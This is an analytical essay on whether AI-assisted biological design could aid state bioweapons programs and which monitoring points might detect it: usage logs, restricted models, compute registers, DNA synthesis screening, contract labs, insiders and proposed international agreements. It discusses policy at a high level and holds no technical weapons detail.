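*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes rapid progress in AI-assisted biological design. Models can now design working proteins that differ greatly from any found in nature. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude has done this autonomously, and laboratory tests confirmed its designs. Researchers have also used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses were viable. No one has published the same result for a new virus that infects people. The models still reproduce some large-scale features of genomes poorly, and an unfamiliar sequence isn't necessarily dangerous.

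General-purpose models have also become more capable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers say their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Others are about to release similarly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The document warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years.

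### How much a state would gain

Experts disagree about how much these tools would help a state that already has skilled laboratories. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 specialists in Washington to discuss the risks. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that some expected design tools to let sophisticated groups attempt more by shortening the design and testing cycle. Others replied that biology still depends on practical skill, that experiments vary and that good data are scarce.

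Chan and colleagues think a state would gain less than a novice in relative terms, because it starts with so much more. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms if the state also had specialists, private data and automated laboratories. This seems right, although nobody has published a measurement.

The published experiments mostly test novices. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Neither result is good evidence of how much AI would help a professional virologist at a military institute. Governments may have tested their own specialists, but they would probably classify the results.

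A workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026 considered whether AI would help terrorists. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records the participants' view that new technology can help but cannot replace the many skills that a usable weapon requires. That is fairly reassuring about small groups, but less so about states, which can hire people with those skills.

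The Soviet program gives some support to the sceptics. Soviet scientists did advanced genetic research for almost two decades, yet Milton Leitenberg found that the weapons in the stockpile in 1990 contained only older types of agent. If the slow part was turning research into weapons, a tool that produced more designs might have made little difference. But automated laboratories could also make testing faster, so the Soviet experience may be a poor guide to a program that combined them with AI design tools.

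The Livermore participants also disagreed about how serious today's state programs are. Some were sceptical of the American government's assessments because so little public information corroborates them. Outsiders will struggle to judge what AI has added to these programs without a good idea of what the programs could do before.

### Who can get the tools

Most biological design tools are easy to obtain and have no built-in safeguards. A survey of 375 of them found that only 3 percent had any. Another study, which Chan and colleagues summarise, counted 1,107 tools in 76 countries and found that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. It examined 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 23 percent of them as having high potential for misuse. Of the tools with that rating, 61.5 percent were fully open source, so anyone could obtain and change them.

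The second percentage describes only a few tools, since 23 percent of 57 is about 13, and 61.5 percent of 13 is 8. The rating also took accessibility into account, so some of the openness among the worst-rated tools comes from how the study graded them. The study also found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how freely its developers shared it, which is more telling. Developers do not seem to have guarded the riskier tools more closely.

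*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, also finds that only a handful of design tools have safeguards. It recommends that the US government's AI testing centre evaluate advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones. Governments would learn from these tests which tools deserve restrictions, but not who was using them.

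### Who could see what

The table lists the main places where someone outside a program might notice its use of AI, with an innocent reason for each observation.

| Point of observation | Who is there | What they could see | An innocent reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on a company's servers | The developer or host | The customer, the requests and the results | Vaccine or drug research |
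| Restricted models and data | The developer or data holder | Who applied, from where and for what purpose | Basic research or biodefence |
| Computing power | Chip sellers and cloud companies | The size and location of large computing jobs | Almost any work with AI |
| DNA synthesis | The supplier and its screening service | The sequence and the buyer | Diagnostic tests or vaccines |
| Automated and contract laboratories | The laboratory's operator | The experiments and their results | Safety tests for a new medicine |
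| Staff | Colleagues and managers | Sometimes the purpose of the work | They know only part of a lawful project |

### Hosted models and usage logs

When a customer uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer can check who the customer is, log each request and result, and close the account. Chan and colleagues recommend monitoring logs for unusual patterns of use and linking the monitoring to an incident response plan. They point out that a log is useful only if somebody examines it. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggests matching the level of access to the risk and watching for anomalies.

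Most biological models cannot be trained to refuse requests that look harmful, as chatbots can, because they work with sequences and structures and receive no information about why the user wants a result. The company providing the model therefore has to rely more on knowing its customers.

In the United States, much of this monitoring is up to the companies. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes safeguards on advanced models as mostly voluntary. It notes that the country has no comprehensive federal system that requires outside audits, incident reports or review before release. The report suggests that licensed private auditors could enforce standards set by the government.

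A customer check is designed to verify that a person belongs to a real institution with a plausible reason for the work. It can stop a lone user with a false identity, but a state's scientists could pass it if they work at a respected university or vaccine institute, or at a company with real clients, as some did in South Africa.

Logs might be more useful once something else had raised suspicion. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, learned from a foreign seller's records how much growth media Iraq had bought. An AI company's log might show that an institute had asked for designs that did not fit its declared work. But the company would need a legal reason to disclose the log, and drug companies would object if their unpublished research could reach a foreign government. The BWC gives no international body the right to ask for such records.

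### Restricted models and training data

A developer can also limit a model to approved researchers, and database operators can restrict sensitive biological data in the same way. Chan and colleagues consider access the most important layer of control for biological models, because a developer can monitor use or withdraw permission only while it still controls the model. Some developers have excluded data on viruses that infect people from their training sets.

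*Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* asks governments to consider when to restrict the weights, code or training data of models with worrying capabilities. It came out of an unofficial dialogue run by INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The recommendations are cautious because open models and data also help honest scientists, including those in countries that cannot afford to build their own.

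Applications for access could help with monitoring. If a military institute that had declared no biodefence work asked for data on dangerous viruses, there would be reason to ask its government why. Refusing access might delay a state without revealing anything further, and a state with its own germ collections could produce some of the data itself. The restrictions would work best against states with few specialists and little data.

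### Computing power

Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so some researchers have proposed monitoring chips roughly as inspectors monitor nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers and a record of each change of ownership. These measures are meant to let governments halt the training of very powerful AI, but the register could also show which countries had enough chips to train large biological models.

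The United States briefly had a reporting rule for biological models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a biological model can be powerful in its field while being much smaller than a leading chatbot. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

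Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, and they cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without a new vote of the full parliament.

Even with an up-to-date threshold, outsiders would learn little about weapons. A notice that a company had trained a biological model would not show what anyone did with it. The American rule also applied to companies, and foreign governments had no duty to report their own training. Using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a register of large training runs would usually not record that use.

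Chip records therefore have the same weakness as counts of high-containment laboratories, which show what a state could do but very little about what it intends. Chip records might still help test a specific claim. For example, if a government said a computing centre served its weather office, a large chip purchase by a military biology institute would be a reason to question that.

### DNA synthesis screening

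A digital design becomes a physical object when someone makes the DNA. Many laboratories order it from specialised companies, and some now have benchtop machines that make it on site. DNA synthesis screening means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is. For years American companies did this voluntarily or under rules that relied on their own assurances that they complied.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work:

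- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and test the screening systems.
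- Reports of flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

The policy will take full effect in October 2027. It does not cover laboratories that use only private money, and a later president could change it. NIST's duties also depend on funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, still called the move to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in Science. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that screening was necessary but only one of many measures, and that the policy applied only in the United States.

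Congress is considering bills that would go further. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen its orders. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter from June whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

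Technical improvements continue alongside the legislation. In a 2025 study, researchers led by Microsoft found gaps in synthesis screening and helped repair them. Google DeepMind has built a trial version of a digital watermark for AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence about what they ship. A watermark could show that a sequence came from a particular tool, but only if the tool's developer had added one, and it would not show why the customer wanted the sequence.

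Screening is better suited to catching individuals than states. A supplier checks whether the buyer is a recognised laboratory with a good reason to handle a dangerous sequence. A government biodefence institute may pass this check without lying, because it is a recognised laboratory and its declared work may require the sequence. The supplier cannot tell whether a secret project will also use the material.

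Orders that cross a border are the most informative, because they leave records that the buyer's government does not control. Eight years of such records could help inspectors reconstruct what an institute had bought. But the American reports go to American authorities. If the US government used them to accuse another state, other BWC members would have to trust its account or ask to see commercial records it might not want to share.

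*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and it wants companies and governments to disclose too little for a bad actor to work out which suppliers are weaker. Limiting disclosure is sensible for preventing misuse, but treaty members would find it harder to compare how well each country supervised its suppliers.

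### Automated and contract laboratories

A company that tests designs for other people may learn more than the company that makes the DNA, because it has to know what the customer wants to measure and it sees the results. A request to test whether a protein binds to a cancer cell looks very different from a request that only a weapons project would make. Most real requests would be less clear-cut, because vaccine and weapons researchers can ask some of the same questions about a germ.

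Robots now carry out some of this work under the direction of AI. Chan and colleagues want a person to authorise risky steps and laboratories to log every instruction, action and result. The Belfer Center's report on AI-enabled biotechnology proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a register of owners. Export controls slowed Iraq's purchases, and the licence would extend the same idea to sales within the United States. Both proposals are recommendations, and other governments would have no obligation to follow them.

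Automation could make a state program harder or easier to investigate. A program with fewer technicians would have fewer possible witnesses, but its machines would produce detailed electronic records of what they did and when. Inspectors would still need permission to enter, but they could then compare those records with the laboratory's purchases, waste and stored samples. Iraqi officials "recreated" paper documents for UNSCOM. Inventing years of instrument records that matched the other evidence would probably be more difficult, though a government with time and good programmers might attempt it.

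### Insiders

Of the people listed in the table, only employees might know what the work is for. Someone at an AI company could notice that a government customer's requests did not fit its stated purpose, and a laboratory scientist could see what happened to the designs afterwards. Vladimir Pasechnik gave Western governments this kind of knowledge about the Soviet program, which they had not gotten from satellite images.

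AI may reduce the number of people who work on a covert program and could later serve as witnesses. CSIS reports that the American biological program employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War and the Japanese one about 3,000. The Iraqi program had about 500. CSIS expects AI to reduce the number of experts that a weapons project needs. Its main concern is terrorists, but the same could happen in a state program. A state would still need some people who understood the whole project, and they are the most valuable witnesses.

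On 28 July 2026, the White House released rules on high-risk life sciences research that place some responsibility on scientists. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the rules restrict dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives germs new or stronger abilities, and certain research abroad. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

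A duty to report is useful, but it does not alone protect an employee whose managers are involved. Jan Lourens, the engineer who tried to raise the alarm about South Africa's program, ended up in front of a general who claimed the weapons as his own. Employees would need to be able to report to someone outside the organisation, and probably outside the country in the case of a secret state program, with protection from dismissal and prosecution. The recipient would also need technical experts who could question the witness.

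Even a good reporting channel at a Western AI company would mostly cover that company's customers. American or European whistleblower laws cannot protect the staff of a foreign military institute, who could face severe punishment for talking to outsiders.

### What a government can do for itself

The central limit on all these controls is that a government can run open-weight models on its own machines and license its own DNA suppliers, so that no foreign company has a log of its requests or a record of its orders. The officials who supervise those suppliers and the laboratories may answer to the leaders who approved the weapons work. In the Soviet Union, several ministries took part in the program and the KGB guarded it, so a report to the authorities would have gone to people who already knew.

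This limit matters most for large countries with advanced industries. A smaller state may have capable scientists but still depend on foreign chips, instruments or DNA, as Iraq depended on foreign growth media, so records outside its control could be valuable. Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence, because a state that could not train a good model may be able to use someone else's. It would still need a laboratory, staff and materials.

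Monitoring individuals may still make state programs slightly easier to find. If most suppliers screen their customers and keep records, a state that relies on foreign sellers will leave more evidence than it would today. But if a state can do without those sellers, the absence of flagged orders or suspicious logs would be very weak evidence that it has no weapons program.

### Proposals for an international agreement

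Several groups have argued that national rules need international support. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called for new global arrangements to detect, deter and punish the development of biological weapons by states and others. Heslop and Keep, in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio*, proposed that Washington and Beijing begin their dialogue with AI tools that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, since neither government wanted terrorists to have such weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes proposed "red lines" for AI, including that developers should prevent it from helping with weapons production.

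In the INHR and CNAS dialogue, experts from rival countries agreed on a fairly detailed text. They included retired generals, diplomats and specialists from the United States, China, Russia, India and several European countries. They recommended checks on DNA customers, a scientific body to advise BWC members, national contact points and talks about possible international agreements. Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were among the organisations that endorsed the text. But the members spoke for themselves, and they asked governments only to "investigate" an agreement. The text does not cover how anyone would check a state's own use of AI.

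### James Lewis's objection

James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks such proposals are premature. In a CEPA article, he argued that governments would first need to see the same danger and agree that they had to address it. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders that common understanding about nuclear war. He saw no equivalent for AI and thought Russia and China seemed unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States.

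Lewis considered two forms that an agreement could take. Leaders could promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but he thought the presidents of the United States, China and Russia were unlikely to take the interest this would require. Or governments could agree on technical thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for the range and payload of missiles. He argued that nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last. He also warned that verification would be difficult and that China might use negotiations to slow American progress. He preferred to amend existing agreements.

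Some of his examples are weak. He overlooks the anthrax letters of 2001 when he writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. He also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan as a mistake about biological weapons, but the United States had alleged chemical weapons. The Sudan case still supports his point that soil samples and satellite images can mislead a government that has no access to a site.

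Other analysts share part of his pessimism. CNAS (2026) judged in May that military AI was the most promising subject for American and Chinese negotiators, and that distrust over COVID-19 would complicate any discussion of misuse. The Livermore workshop concluded that the BWC had been unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members. A new agreement on AI would probably have the same problem, because it would have the same members.

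### Replies to Lewis

Lewis's alternative, amending existing treaties, is hardly more realistic than the agreements he rejects. If political interest is the obstacle to those agreements, it will obstruct an amendment too. BWC members have spent four years trying to agree on a group that would only discuss verification, and any one of them can block the result.

A promise not to design biological weapons with AI would add little to the law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons however a state designs them. But the treaty lacks a way to check compliance. An agreement would therefore be more useful if it dealt with records and access, for example by letting investigators request DNA orders or AI usage logs once they had grounds for suspicion. Powerful states might well refuse such an agreement.

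His objection to thresholds is sound for a treaty that fixes a number permanently, but less persuasive if a technical body can update the number, as NIST is supposed to do with the list of sequences that American suppliers must look for. Governments would still have to give that body enough independence, and they have struggled to agree on this in Geneva.

Some international coordination may not need a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy on DNA screening with efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. The Federation of American Scientists' participants also thought that meetings between scientists could establish norms while formal diplomacy was slow.

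These replies work mainly for controls on companies and individuals. A Chinese or Russian supplier might adopt American screening standards to win customers, and both governments have an interest in keeping dangerous DNA away from terrorists. But that would not commit either government to letting foreigners see what its military institutes were designing. Lewis's doubts about verification are hard to answer on that point.

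BWC members could start by adding a question to the forms for their yearly declarations, a smaller step than an AI treaty. They last revised the forms in 2011, before modern design tools existed. In answer, each government would report which biodefence institutes use such tools, for what general purpose, and who supervises the country's DNA suppliers. A government could lie, but its answer would be on record, and a defector, a foreign supplier or an inspector might later contradict it.
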